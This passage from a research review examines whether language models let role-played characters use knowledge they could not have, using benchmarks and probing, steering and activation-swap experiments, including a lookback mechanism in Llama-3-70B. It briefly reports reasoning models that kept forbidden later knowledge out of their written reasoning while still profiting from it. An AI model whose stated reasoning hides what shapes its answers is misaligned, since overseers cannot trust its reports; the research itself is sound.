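| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71 | 78 | 6 | 67 |

The proprietary models used the fact in at least 99% of the control scenes, where the character had access to it, so they were not just refusing to respond.

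Zhang tested the effect of format because two open-weight models had given inconsistent results. Gemma-4-31B leaked speech the character had not heard at 51 points in the game scenes but at 4 in the simpler ones, and Qwen3.8-27B did so at 60 and 9 respectively. Zhang took the simpler prompts and swapped in four features of the game prompts: the general instructions, the description of the character, the layout of the scene record and the companion's question. None of these changed what the character could hear.

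Changing the layout alone raised Gemma-4-31B's net use from 0 to 62 points. Changing only the character's description raised Qwen3.8-27B's net use from 9 to 68 points. Both effects appeared again on 96 new scenes, where Gemma-4-31B's net use rose from 0 to 96 points. With all four changes, average net use across the 11 open-weight models rose from 64 to 97 points.

Gemma-4-31B's score of zero was therefore poor evidence that it could keep a character's secrets in general. text-davinci-003 had shown a similar weakness when an extra space changed its answer about the transparent bag. The scores of GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 are better evidence, because they stayed at or below 1 point in both formats. But the scenes are short and have only one hidden fact each, so the results do not show how these models would handle a long story with many characters.

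### Writing as the author and thinking first

Zhang suggests that models give characters knowledge they could not have because of the fiction in their training data. Novels often translate foreign speech for the reader and report things the characters don't notice, so a model may continue a scene from the viewpoint of someone who knows everything. This fits Andreas's idea that a model infers the beliefs of a text's author, since a story's author usually knows all the facts.

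To test the explanation, Zhang had the open-weight models write the character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character. Net use was 76 points for unknown languages and 81 for unheard speech, compared with 82 and 87 in role-play. The explanation predicts similar results, but they are weak evidence for it. A competent author would also keep John from mentioning the basket, and models that paid little attention to either instruction would produce the same result.

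An explicit rule that the character knows only what they could perceive and understand lowered net use by about 20 points, but it remained above 60. The rule also lowered permitted use by 9 points, so part of the improvement came from characters leaving out things they did know.

Letting seven open-weight models reason before replying made little difference on average. Their net use barely changed for unknown languages and fell by 8.5 points for unheard speech, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse with unknown languages. In one case it wrote in its reasoning that two people were gossiping "in a language he doesn't understand", then revealed where the wallet was in its reply. Claude Sonnet 5.5 benefited much more. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high reduced its net use for unknown languages from 26 to 3 points, with no loss of permitted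 use.

### Showing the model only what the character observes

The most reliable fix was to remove the hidden fact from the prompt. Zhang used the scene record to replace each event the character had missed with what they could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Average net use across the four kinds of scene fell from 61 points to zero, while permitted use barely changed. The hidden location also no longer affected where characters searched.

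Deleting the whole event from the prompt also stopped the leaks, but it removed details the characters could have observed. In the four models Zhang examined more closely, characters then mentioned the observable part of an event in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the prompt described that part.

Filtering worked less well when the model did it. Zhang asked each model to list what the character could perceive and then reply from the list. In the game scenes this cut net use by 65% on average, but some models put the secret on the list. GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden object or place in 91% of its lists for unknown languages.

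Removing facts a character could not know from the prompt works because the software tracks the character's knowledge, so the model no longer has to. This method needs an accurate record of who perceived what, which ordinary stories do not include. Many simulations instead let one model see every speaker's information and write all the lines. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, found that language models did better at simulated social interactions this way than when each speaker's private information was hidden from the others. Such results may be misleading, since real people cannot read each other's minds.

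### Knowing that Mary is unaware

Other studies have found a similar gap between stating what someone knows and applying it, as Riemer and colleagues did in games. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. These are the percentages of correct answers:

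| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

The scores in the first column may overstate the models' ability. The first question is always about a character who does not know the hidden fact, so a model that always answers "no" gets a perfect score on it. This could be why Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on it while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%. The stories have no true-belief condition that would reveal this.

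The low scores on the other two questions are more informative. Scores far below 50% on the last question mean the models consistently judged Mary by what the reader knows. When Gu and colleagues included the model's own answer about Mary's awareness in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on her behaviour and from 25% to 84% on whether that behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42% on the last question.

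A general instruction to think step by step helped less. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o wrote at length about the danger and predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. Its answer did not mention that the neighbour could not see the snake.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, used longer stories based on human-written fiction. In one, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus, who runs into the trees and finds an injured person. Mark calls, but Rufus does not bring the stick back. The models had to predict whether Mark would look for Rufus or call 911. Two people answered 92% of such questions correctly, though each answered only 50 questions. Claude 4.5 Opus was the best model with 69%, GPT-5.4 scored 61%, and GPT-4o did no better than guessing.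 Scores were similar when the models wrote their own predictions instead of choosing between two.

The researchers also tested whether models can detect when a character in someone else's story uses knowledge the character could not have. They rewrote 500 stories to include this error and mixed them with the 500 originals. People classified 76% of the stories correctly, and Claude 4.5 Opus 68%. GPT-5.4 flagged only 27% of the rewritten stories. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 86% of them, but it also wrongly flagged most of the originals.

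Telling the models to pay attention to what each character knows raised accuracy by an average of 14.8 percentage points when they predicted actions and 12.6 when they looked for errors. The first gain is hard to interpret because the correct action is always the one a character unaware of the hidden fact would take. The instruction may have made models choose that action more often without improving how well they track what the character knows. A similar bias cannot explain the second gain, because half of the stories contain no error and a model that just reported errors more often would get more of those wrong.

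### Facts learned in training

A model can also leak facts that appear nowhere in the prompt. In *TIMECHARA*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) had models play characters from four series of novels at particular moments in their lives. For example, a model playing Harry Potter in his first year at school should not know whom he will marry. The prompt included an instruction not to mention anything that happens later, but GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to only 46% of questions about the future, compared with 90% of questions about events the character had witnessed.

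The researchers then had the model first work out when the event took place. If the event was in the character's future, they added a warning not to answer the question or mention any later events. GPT-4o's score on questions about the future rose to 94.5%, but GPT-3.5's rose only from 29% to 47.5%, so the method seems to need a fairly capable model. These models are now old, and the warning told them not to answer as well as reminding them of the date.

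Newer models have similar trouble. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) asked models playing Shakespeare whether they knew Beth Harmon, a fictional chess player from a modern television series, and in a separate run asked who taught her to play. A model that says it does not know her should choose "I cannot answer that question", but many chose the right name. In 88% of cases involving modern people and characters, GPT-5.5 recognised that its character would not know the person but still answered the question about them. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 56%.

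For questions about modern objects, such as what Shakespeare does when his smartphone battery dies, the rates were only 4.5% and 7%. One possible reason is that the question about Beth Harmon looks like an ordinary quiz question with a correct answer among the options, while the question about Shakespeare's smartphone has no correct answer that a model could have learned.

Leaked knowledge can also affect an answer without appearing in its wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to forecast events using only what people knew before January 2023. The models still did much better on events from before their training ended than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap.

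To check that the earlier events were not just easier to predict, the researchers compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average error of 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data did not, had 0.204. The error is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. On questions whose answers neither had seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. Models trained to reason kept references to later events out of almost all their written reasoning, but they benefited more from the forbidden knowledge than other models did. A model could likewise keep the word "basket" out of a character's lines and still have the character head toward it.

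### First-person and third-person beliefs

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, found that models have more trouble recognizing a false belief when the user holds it. When a user said "I believe that p", where p was false, and asked whether they believed p, models correctly answered yes only 54.4% of the time. When someone else, such as Mary, held the false belief, models were right 80.7% of the time.

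The researchers published an expanded version in 2025 that tested 24 models. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports that models released since GPT-4o scored 62.6% on first-person false beliefs and 95% on third-person ones. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the models tended to correct the user's mistake instead of acknowledging the belief.

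The models can evidently report a belief that contradicts their training, because they do so for Mary. They more likely fail with the user's belief because they treat it as a mistake to correct. In role-play, a companion's question may trigger the same habit, so the model gives correct information that its character does not have.

### Why does the hidden fact get through?

One explanation is that the model does not track what the character knows. This fits Phi-4, which often misread who could hear. It also fits the results of Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025). *Concept Incongruence* reports that models role-playing someone who had died went on answering questions about years after that person's death. The models' activations did not reliably represent whether the person was dead.

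Most of the models in Zhang's study could say what the character perceived when asked directly. This is limited evidence that they may track what the character perceived without using it in the reply. A model can often copy the answer from the scene record, and the question may prompt it to work out something it had ignored while writing the reply. The improvements after reminders in the studies by Gu, Yang, Ahn and their colleagues are ambiguous for the same reason. The reply about the parking lot is better evidence, because the character's ignorance and the leaked fact appear side by side.

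It is also possible that the model knows the character's limits but takes its task to be sharing information. Suzgun and colleagues' results support this, as does the higher net use when a companion asks directly what someone said. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) describes a similar conflict when models simulate pupils, because they are trained to give helpful and accurate answers but must play someone with limited knowledge. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real pupils averaged 69% on a set of questions, while GPT-5.4 scored 97% when told to answer like a pupil.

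A tendency to be helpful cannot fully explain the leaks, though. Characters acted on facts they could not have known, searching in places they had no reason to choose. An explicit rule against using such facts did not prevent most of the leaks. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models, which are not trained to be helpful, also struggle to set aside what a persona would not know.

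Models probably differ in why they let characters say things they could not know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost stopped doing this when it reasoned for longer, so it could keep to what the character knew but did not always do so in a quick reply. GLM-4.7-Flash sometimes noted in its reasoning that the character could not know something, then included it in the character's lines anyway. When a model replies without written reasoning, we cannot tell from the reply alone whether it ignored what the character knew or worked it out and failed to use it.

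## Can a character's belief be read from a model's activations, and does the model use it?

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while predicting the next word, can help show whether it has worked out what a character knows, even when its reply doesn't reveal this. Researchers can examine activations only in models with public weights. Most of the results below come from models that are small or old by today's standards.

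### Reading, steering and swapping

Suppose that one layer of a model produced only two numbers at the last word before the blank. They are about (2, 1) in stories where John missed the move and (−2, 1) in stories where he saw it. Researchers could train a linear probe to tell these stories apart:

p(missed) = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is the activation, w is the list of weights the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. With w = (1, 0) and b = 0, the probe gives 0.88 for (2, 1) and 0.12 for (−2, 1). So the activations carry information about what John saw, but later layers might not use it.

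Steering changes the activation while the model is running. Subtracting 4w from (2, 1) gives (−2, 1), the activation for a story in which John saw the move. If the log-odds of "box" then fall, the direction w affects the answer. But steering can create activations that never occur naturally, or favour one answer regardless of what John saw.

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the story in which John saw the move, saves the model's activation at one point, and inserts it at the same point in the story in which he missed the move. If the activation carries John's view, the answer should shift from "box" towards "basket". Sahin and colleagues score the swap by how far it moves the log-odds towards the predicted answer, so a change from −2 to 0.5 in the log-odds of "basket" against "box" scores 2.5. But the activation might carry only the word "basket", so the experimenter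 also needs pairs of stories in which John's view changes and the correct word does not.

An activation usually carries several properties at once, each spread over many numbers. Suppose an activation has two numbers. Whether John saw the move shifts both up or down together, while the story's setting, home or work, shifts them in opposite directions. The activation is (3, 1) when John missed the move at home and (−3, −1) when he saw it at work. Copying only the first number from the second activation into the first gives (−3, 1), which matches no story. Copying only the part that the two numbers share gives (−1, −3), the activation for a story in which John saw the move at home.

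Distributed alignment search learns which part to swap. If t is the activation in the story being altered and s is the one from the paired story, the new activation is

t + UUᵀ(s − t),

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1. In the example, U is the single direction (1, 1)/√2. The search adjusts U, but not the model, until swaps produce the predicted answer as often as possible on a set of training pairs. Researchers then test U on new pairs. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

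### Tracking the state of the world

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for something simpler than a belief: the current state of the things that a text describes. They used two early transformers, BART and T5. One set of texts gives the starting contents of several beakers, followed by instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Another comes from a text-based game with keys, chests and doors. A reader has to work out most later states from the actions. These are the results for linear probes:

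| What the probe used | Beakers completely right | Game states completely right |
|---|---|---|
| T5's activations | 75.5% | 53.8% |
| A network with random weights | 64.9% | 11.3% |
| No network, assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 9.7% |

T5's lead is small for single beakers because most of them keep their original contents. It is much larger for complete game states, where a probe has to get every object right.

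Li and colleagues then swapped activations between two texts. The first text describes emptying one beaker, and the second describes emptying another. They took the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text and put them into the first. The result should represent two empty beakers, a combination that neither text had produced. T5's next instruction was consistent with both beakers being empty 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the original texts, so the model used this information when it continued the text. No character in these texts sees or misses an event, so the experiment concerns what is true in the story, not what a character believes.

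### Finding a protagonist's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, applied the same approach to the BigToM stories. They followed each story with a statement and recorded the output of every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct at the last token. For each head, they trained one probe to say whether the statement was true and another to say whether the protagonist would think so. These are the right answers for the story about Noor and the milk:

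| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | True, and Noor thinks so | False, and Noor thinks so |
| Noor misses the swap | True, but Noor thinks it false | False, but Noor thinks it true |

Many heads showed whether the statement was true, the best with 97.8% accuracy. Most were no better than chance at showing what Noor would think. The best head for this averaged 78.3% accuracy over 100 random splits of the data, and the top ten were all in the same layer, about a third of the way through the model.

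Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, probed the residual stream of 12 Llama-2 and Pythia models on the same stories. The probes could predict whether the statement was true from the first layers, and their accuracy reached 95% even in the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. The protagonist's view became readable only in the middle layers. Accuracy on it rose to about 80% in Llama-2 13B but only about 60% in Pythia 12B, probably because Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

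Further training to follow requests raised accuracy on the protagonist's view by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2 7B and 26 in Pythia 6.9B, but made little difference in Llama-2 70B. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) also fitted curves relating accuracy to model size. Each Llama-2 curve is fitted to only three models, so it shows little beyond an upward trend.

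Bortoletto and colleagues repeated the experiment with altered prompts. Accuracy on the protagonist's view generally fell when they added ten random tokens, specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, or added a statement from another story. It rose when they stated the protagonist's original belief. Accuracy on whether the statement was true stayed at about 95% or higher.

Results differ in other models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found many attention heads in the video-language model LLaVA-Next-Video that revealed the protagonist's view. *CoSToM* (2026) recovered mental states in Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 best from the early layers, including the first four. Activations in these layers are still close to the words of the prompt, so the decoder may have done much of the inference itself.

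### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

The words of a story determine what its characters believe. Any activation that preserves enough of those words therefore contains the information needed to infer the beliefs, even if the model has not inferred them. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) separates decoders that use one sentence's activations from those that combine several sentences, because a decoder that combines sentences can do some of the tracking itself.

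Even a simple probe can exploit the wording. In BigToM's true- and false-belief stories, the situation always changes, so the statement describing the change is always true. Many of these statements, such as that the flowers are wilted, the coral is damaged or the projector is off, are easy to recognise without the story. This may be how a probe on a tiny Pythia model got 95% right. Including BigToM's control stories, in which nothing relevant changes, would make this cue much less useful.

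The protagonist's view is harder for a probe to get right from other information in the activation. If an activation records separately which statement the prompt contains and whether Noor saw the swap, a linear probe can only add a score for one to a score for the other. The total scores for "almond, saw" and "oat, missed" therefore have the same sum as those for "oat, saw" and "almond, missed". To classify all four cases correctly, the probe would need the first two totals to be above zero and the other two below it, which would make the sums different. It can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%.

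Accuracy above 75% suggests that the model has combined the two facts into something closer to Noor's belief. Mistral's best head exceeds that threshold by about three points and Llama-2 13B's by about five, while Pythia 12B's falls well below it. Zhu and colleagues got higher accuracy using a probe with a hidden layer. Such a probe can combine the two facts itself, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the model has combined them.

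Several controls help, but each leaves something open:

| Control | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels and retrain the probe | Whether the probe can fit arbitrary labels | Shuffling also removes the link between the labels and word cues |
| Use a network with random weights | Whether scrambled words are enough | Training may improve the encoding of words, not beliefs |
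| Test on stories from a new template | Whether the probe relies on one set of phrases | Both templates may share phrases such as "does not see" |
| Match the wording | Whether the probe relies on those phrases | Other cues may remain |

To match the wording, an experimenter could write that Noor "does not see the musician, but sees her coworker swapping the milk". A probe that relied on "does not see" would misclassify this story.

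Bortoletto and colleagues found that probes trained on shuffled labels performed at chance. They also recovered most of the original accuracy with much smaller probes that used only the main directions of variation in the activations. They conclude that the probes detected structured representations of belief rather than spurious correlations. The controls make memorisation unlikely, but the phrase "does not see" is a real pattern in the stories, and a small probe trained on the correct labels could still use it.

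### What steering changed

Zhu and colleagues steered 16 heads and had the models answer questions about the protagonist's belief. One of their directions came from a probe that sorted the prompts into the four cases for Noor. It pushed the model towards the case where the statement is false but she thinks it true. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Direction | Mistral: saw | Mistral: missed | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: saw | DeepSeek: missed | DeepSeek: both |
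|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Protagonist thinks it true | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Statement is false | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| False, but protagonist thinks it true | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering Mistral towards the protagonist's view alone had almost no effect, although a probe could read that view from the same attention heads. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong signal about reality overrode it. It is also possible that the model does not use the steering direction to answer.

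Steering along the direction for a false statement that the protagonist believes had a large effect on Mistral's answers. This is evidence that some of what the probe found can influence answers, but what it found need not be a belief. The probe can sort the four cases using two separate facts: which statement the prompt contains and whether Noor saw the swap. Steering may therefore have added only the information that she had missed something. Zhu and colleagues' analysis fits this reading, because the sentence about whether the protagonist saw the change was among those that most influenced the direction.

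Mistral also began with a strong bias towards answering according to reality. Reducing that bias could let its answers reflect an existing sensitivity to whether Noor saw the change, without strengthening that sensitivity. DeepSeek became more accurate on stories where the protagonist missed the change but less accurate on those where the protagonist saw it. It got both versions right no more often than when its activations were pushed in a random direction.

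Some of the improvement had nothing to do with beliefs. In one story, a cat crushes Juan's tomatoes without his noticing. Before steering, Mistral correctly wrote that Juan believes they are "ripe and perfect", but put the wrong option letter next to it. At least three of the 33 false-belief answers that steering corrected had this kind of error.

Bortoletto and colleagues steered models without a probe. They averaged the difference in activations between stories followed by a correct answer and the same stories followed by an incorrect one, then added the resulting vector while the model answered. Llama-2 70B's score for getting both versions right rose from 78% to 95% on beliefs. It also rose from 48% to 73% on actions, although the vector came only from the belief task. They describe the vector as a direction for taking another agent's perspective. It could also be a direction for answering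 questions about a story correctly, since they made it by contrasting correct and incorrect answers.

Without steering, some of the smaller models probably chose the same option letter every time. Llama-2 7B and, in the earlier version of Bortoletto and colleagues' paper, three of the Pythia models scored exactly 44% on true-belief stories, on false-belief stories and on getting both right, in all three tasks. They therefore got the same stories right in both versions, whereas a model that always followed reality would get one version right and the other wrong. Steering Pythia 1B with Zhu and colleagues' method raised every score to 54%, which may just mean that the model switched to the other letter.

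### When does an internal state count as a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria that a belief representation can meet to different degrees. The paper is mainly about what a model itself believes about the world, so to apply the criteria to Noor, we have to compare the representation with what the story implies she thinks.

Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly right on suitable questions, and the probes for Noor's view are only moderately accurate. Even high accuracy would not be enough, because a probe may be detecting another property that coincides with the one researchers are looking for. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a probe for true sentences that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

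Coherence requires consistent answers across rephrasings, negations and combinations of sentences. If the probe indicates that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, it should also indicate that she does not believe it contains only almond milk. The drop after Bortoletto and colleagues added random tokens is evidence against coherence, since the tokens did not change what the characters believed. Coherence also doesn't show whose belief a probe is reading, because Noor's beliefs and her coworker's are each consistent.

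Uniformity requires the same representation, read in the same way, to work across subjects. Zhu and colleagues tested this with ToMi, a set of stories in a very different style from BigToM's, and the results partly support it. Heads that did well on BigToM tended to do well on ToMi (correlation 0.86), but the directions for the two datasets were only moderately similar. Steering Mistral with the BigToM direction raised its score on ToMi's false-belief questions from 63.8% to 71%, but its overall ToMi score only from 66% to 67.9%.

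A model uses a representation if the representation guides what the model does. The steering results support the claim that the model uses some direction related to false beliefs, but not that it uses the direction that best separates what Noor thinks is true from what she thinks is false. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) similarly distinguishes a stored value from the part of the model that selects between belief and reality. Interchange interventions can test more directly whether a model uses a representation, and *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a specific mechanism for how it does so.

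A probe for a character's belief also needs to be tested for whether it tracks the right character. The BigToM probes target only one person's belief per story, so they could succeed by detecting a general signal that somebody is mistaken. Probing for both Noor's belief and her coworker's in the same story would distinguish that signal from a representation of each person's belief.

### Swaps that succeed too easily

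Interchange interventions can also mislead if the method for choosing what to swap is too flexible. Distributed alignment search can only select directions in the activations, but a more flexible method could transform the activations with a neural network, swap part of the result and transform it back. That network could compute where John would look from the activations and then produce whatever activation makes the model output "basket". The swap would succeed even if the model itself did not represent what John saw.

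*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that with no limits on the transformation, a successful swap is no evidence of which algorithm a model uses. Its experiments reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in untrained models with random weights. Allowing only linear transformations reduces the problem, but this relies on the assumption that models store information linearly and could miss a belief that a model stores differently.

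Researchers looking for John's belief can run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If swaps work about as well there, their success is not evidence that the trained model tracks what John knows. Researchers can also keep the swapped part small and test the swaps on stories with new wording, such as one in which John sees the move in a shop window. A transformation that had only learned which phrases go with which answers should fail on these stories.

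## How does a described observation reach the answer inside the model?

A story may say early on that Bob can see what Carla is doing, but a model needs this fact only when a question about Bob comes up many words later. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues used interchange interventions to trace how the information gets from the story to the question in the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

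They wrote a new set of stories, CausalToM, because each swap needs two prompts that differ in one element and both make sense. BigToM stories are hard to edit this way. In one, opening a gate releases water, so an edit that keeps the gate closed leaves the flood later in the story without a cause.

In one CausalToM story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt explains that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and it tells the model to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about a container. Some versions add two sentences about who can see whom. These are the correct answers:

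| What does … believe … contains? | Nobody sees the other's actions | Bob can observe Carla, but not the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, the bottle | beer | beer |
| Bob, the cup | unknown | coffee |
| Carla, the bottle | unknown | unknown |
| Carla, the cup | coffee | coffee |

These stories contrast knowing what is in a container with not knowing. Nobody in them holds a false belief, because nobody changes what is in a container after someone has seen it.

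### Ordering IDs, addresses and pointers

As the model reads the story, it gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, a signal in the residual stream that marks whether the word is the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer get a "first" ID, and Carla, the cup and coffee get a "second" ID. The ID does not depend on the word itself, so Carla would get the "first" ID if her sentence came first.

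The model uses these IDs in what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It copies one piece of information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the address, sits beside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The copy at the later token is called the pointer. Because the two copies match, an attention head can use the pointer to find the address and bring the payload forward.

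The matching uses the ordinary arithmetic of attention. A head computes a query vector q from the later token and a key vector kₛ from each earlier token s. The share of its attention that goes to token s is proportional to

exp(q · kₛ / √d),

where d is the number of entries in each vector. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, and that the expression in brackets is 5 where the address matches the pointer and 1 where it does not. The head then gives 98% of its attention to the matching token and copies information mostly from there.

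To answer "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the model uses two lookbacks in a row. The first, the binding lookback, identifies which drink the question is about. At the word "coffee", the model has stored an address that combines the IDs of the second character and the second container, with the payload "second drink". The address at "beer" combines the IDs of the first character and the first container, with the payload "first drink". The question mentions Carla and the cup, the second character and container, so the model copies their IDs to the last token of the prompt as a pointer. This pointer matches the address at "coffee", so the attention head retrieves "second drink".

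The binding lookback has given the last token the drink's ID but not its name. In the answer lookback, the model uses that ID as a new pointer. The pointer matches the same ID at the word "coffee", and the model retrieves the payload there, which is the word itself.

The model reads the story before the question, so Prakash and colleagues suggest that it makes sense for the model to label information with addresses and leave it in place until a question requires it.

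### Finding the layers

Swaps at different tokens and layers showed where the model holds each piece of information:

| Information | Token | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| IDs of the characters and containers | Their names in the story | 20–34 |
| Address and payload for the binding lookback | The drinks in the story | 33–38 |
| ID of the drink that answers the question | The last token | 34–52 |
| Name of that drink | The last token | After 56 |

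To find the addresses, Prakash and colleagues reversed the two sentences of the story, so that Carla fills her cup before Bob fills his bottle. They took the activations at each drink in the reversed story and put them at the same drink in the original. This kept each drink's name the same but changed its ordering ID. When they did this between layers 33 and 38, the model answered with the other drink, so it would say "beer" when asked about Carla's cup. Activations that carried only the drinks' names could not have had this effect.

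Another swap changed the IDs at the characters' and containers' names. It altered the answer only when the researchers kept the activations at the drinks fixed. The lookback account predicts this. If the drinks' activations can change, the new IDs reach both the addresses and the pointer, so the two still match and the model gives its original answer. Fixing the drinks' activations keeps the old addresses, so the new pointer leads to the wrong drink.

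### How "coffee" turns into "beer"

The most revealing experiment uses a second prompt that reverses the order of the characters and their containers and changes the drinks. For instance, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with water. The question is still about Carla's cup, so the correct answer changes from "coffee" in the original prompt to "tea" in the second. The researchers copied the last token's activations from the second prompt into the original, one layer at a time.

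Swapping after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", because the last token already held the name of the answer and the swap copied it. But when the swap came between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both prompts.

An ID meaning "first drink" explains why the model answers "beer", since the first drink is tea in the second prompt and beer in the original. If the activations from the second prompt had contained the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea", and if they had contained nothing relevant, it would have kept answering "coffee". They cannot have contained "beer" either, because the second prompt never mentions it.

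When the researchers swapped the last token's vector, the model gave the predicted answer almost every time across 80 pairs of stories. They swapped the entire vector, so no learned transformation could have created the effect. They then searched for the smallest part of the vector that would have the same effect. In a space with 8,192 dimensions, 20 directions were enough to carry the pointer and 33 to carry the drink's name.

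### When one character can see another

So far, the characters know only about their own actions. Adding the described observation "Bob can observe Carla's actions" to the prompt changes the answer about Bob and the cup from "unknown" to "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model forms a visibility ID at this sentence, representing who can see whom. A third lookback, the visibility lookback, then uses the ID to bring information about Carla into the processing of a question about Bob. To test this, they took activations from a prompt in which Bob can see Carla and put them into one in which he can't:

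| Tokens whose activations they swapped | Layers where "unknown" changed to the drink |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentence | 10–23 |
| The question and the start of the answer | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Up to layer 23, the information is still in the visibility sentence, so changing it there is enough. After layer 31, the payload has reached the question, and changing it there is enough. Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap works by itself. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model has by then made two copies of the visibility ID, an address at the sentence and a pointer at the later tokens. Swapping only one leaves the two mismatched, so the payload stays where it is. Swapping both restores the match.

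The gap rules out a single copying step. If the model had moved the fact from the sentence to the question at one layer, swapping the question would start to work as soon as swapping the sentence stopped. But a plain transfer in several stages could also leave a gap, because each place would hold only part of the information partway through. The combined swap can't show whether this happened, since it replaces almost everything the model has computed from the visibility sentence onwards.

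The payload is also uncertain, though Prakash and colleagues think it is probably Carla's ordering ID. If so, the question about Bob and the cup would pick up Carla's ID, which together with the cup's ID matches the address at "coffee". As a test, they prevented the last visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences. The swaps then worked less often, even after the layers where the characters' IDs form. The sentence must therefore collect something important from earlier in the prompt, but the test does not identify what.

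It is also unclear how the model arrives at "unknown". When Bob can't see Carla, the pointer for Bob and the cup combines the first character with the second container, so it matches half of each address. An attention head's attention always adds up to 100%, so a failed match does not by itself produce the answer "unknown". The study's pseudocode has a rule for each matching address but none for when neither matches. This matters for leaks, because when a character leaks a fact, the model should have answered "unknown" for that character.

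Sahin and colleagues measured attention in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on, and the owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. In false-belief stories like this one, the heads that retrieve the answer attended mostly to the old location. The researchers then computed the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts in the last token's residual stream. When they subtracted this difference just before these heads, the heads attended more to the current location. Adding it to true-belief prompts had the opposite effect.

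Transferring only the altered queries into an otherwise unchanged model moved its answer in the same direction, but by less. This is good evidence that a signal about what Alice missed affects where the heads attend to get the answer. Sahin and colleagues caution that with only two possible locations, a pointer is hard to distinguish from a simple bias in the heads' queries.

### How far the findings extend

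The main experiments used only stories whose questions Llama-3-70B-Instruct had answered correctly, so the results describe how the model succeeds and can't explain its mistakes. The prompt also makes the task easier than it would be in ordinary fiction, because it includes an explanation of how beliefs form, explicit statements of who can see whom, and a direct question.

The task is too hard for many models. Of the 15 that Prakash and colleagues tested, only three scored above 80% both with and without the visibility sentences: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Llama-3-70B-Instruct got 95% right without them and 92% with them, while the 8B version got 35% and 9%. Swapping whole vectors in the other two successful models gave the same pattern of results, so the mechanism is not unique to one model.

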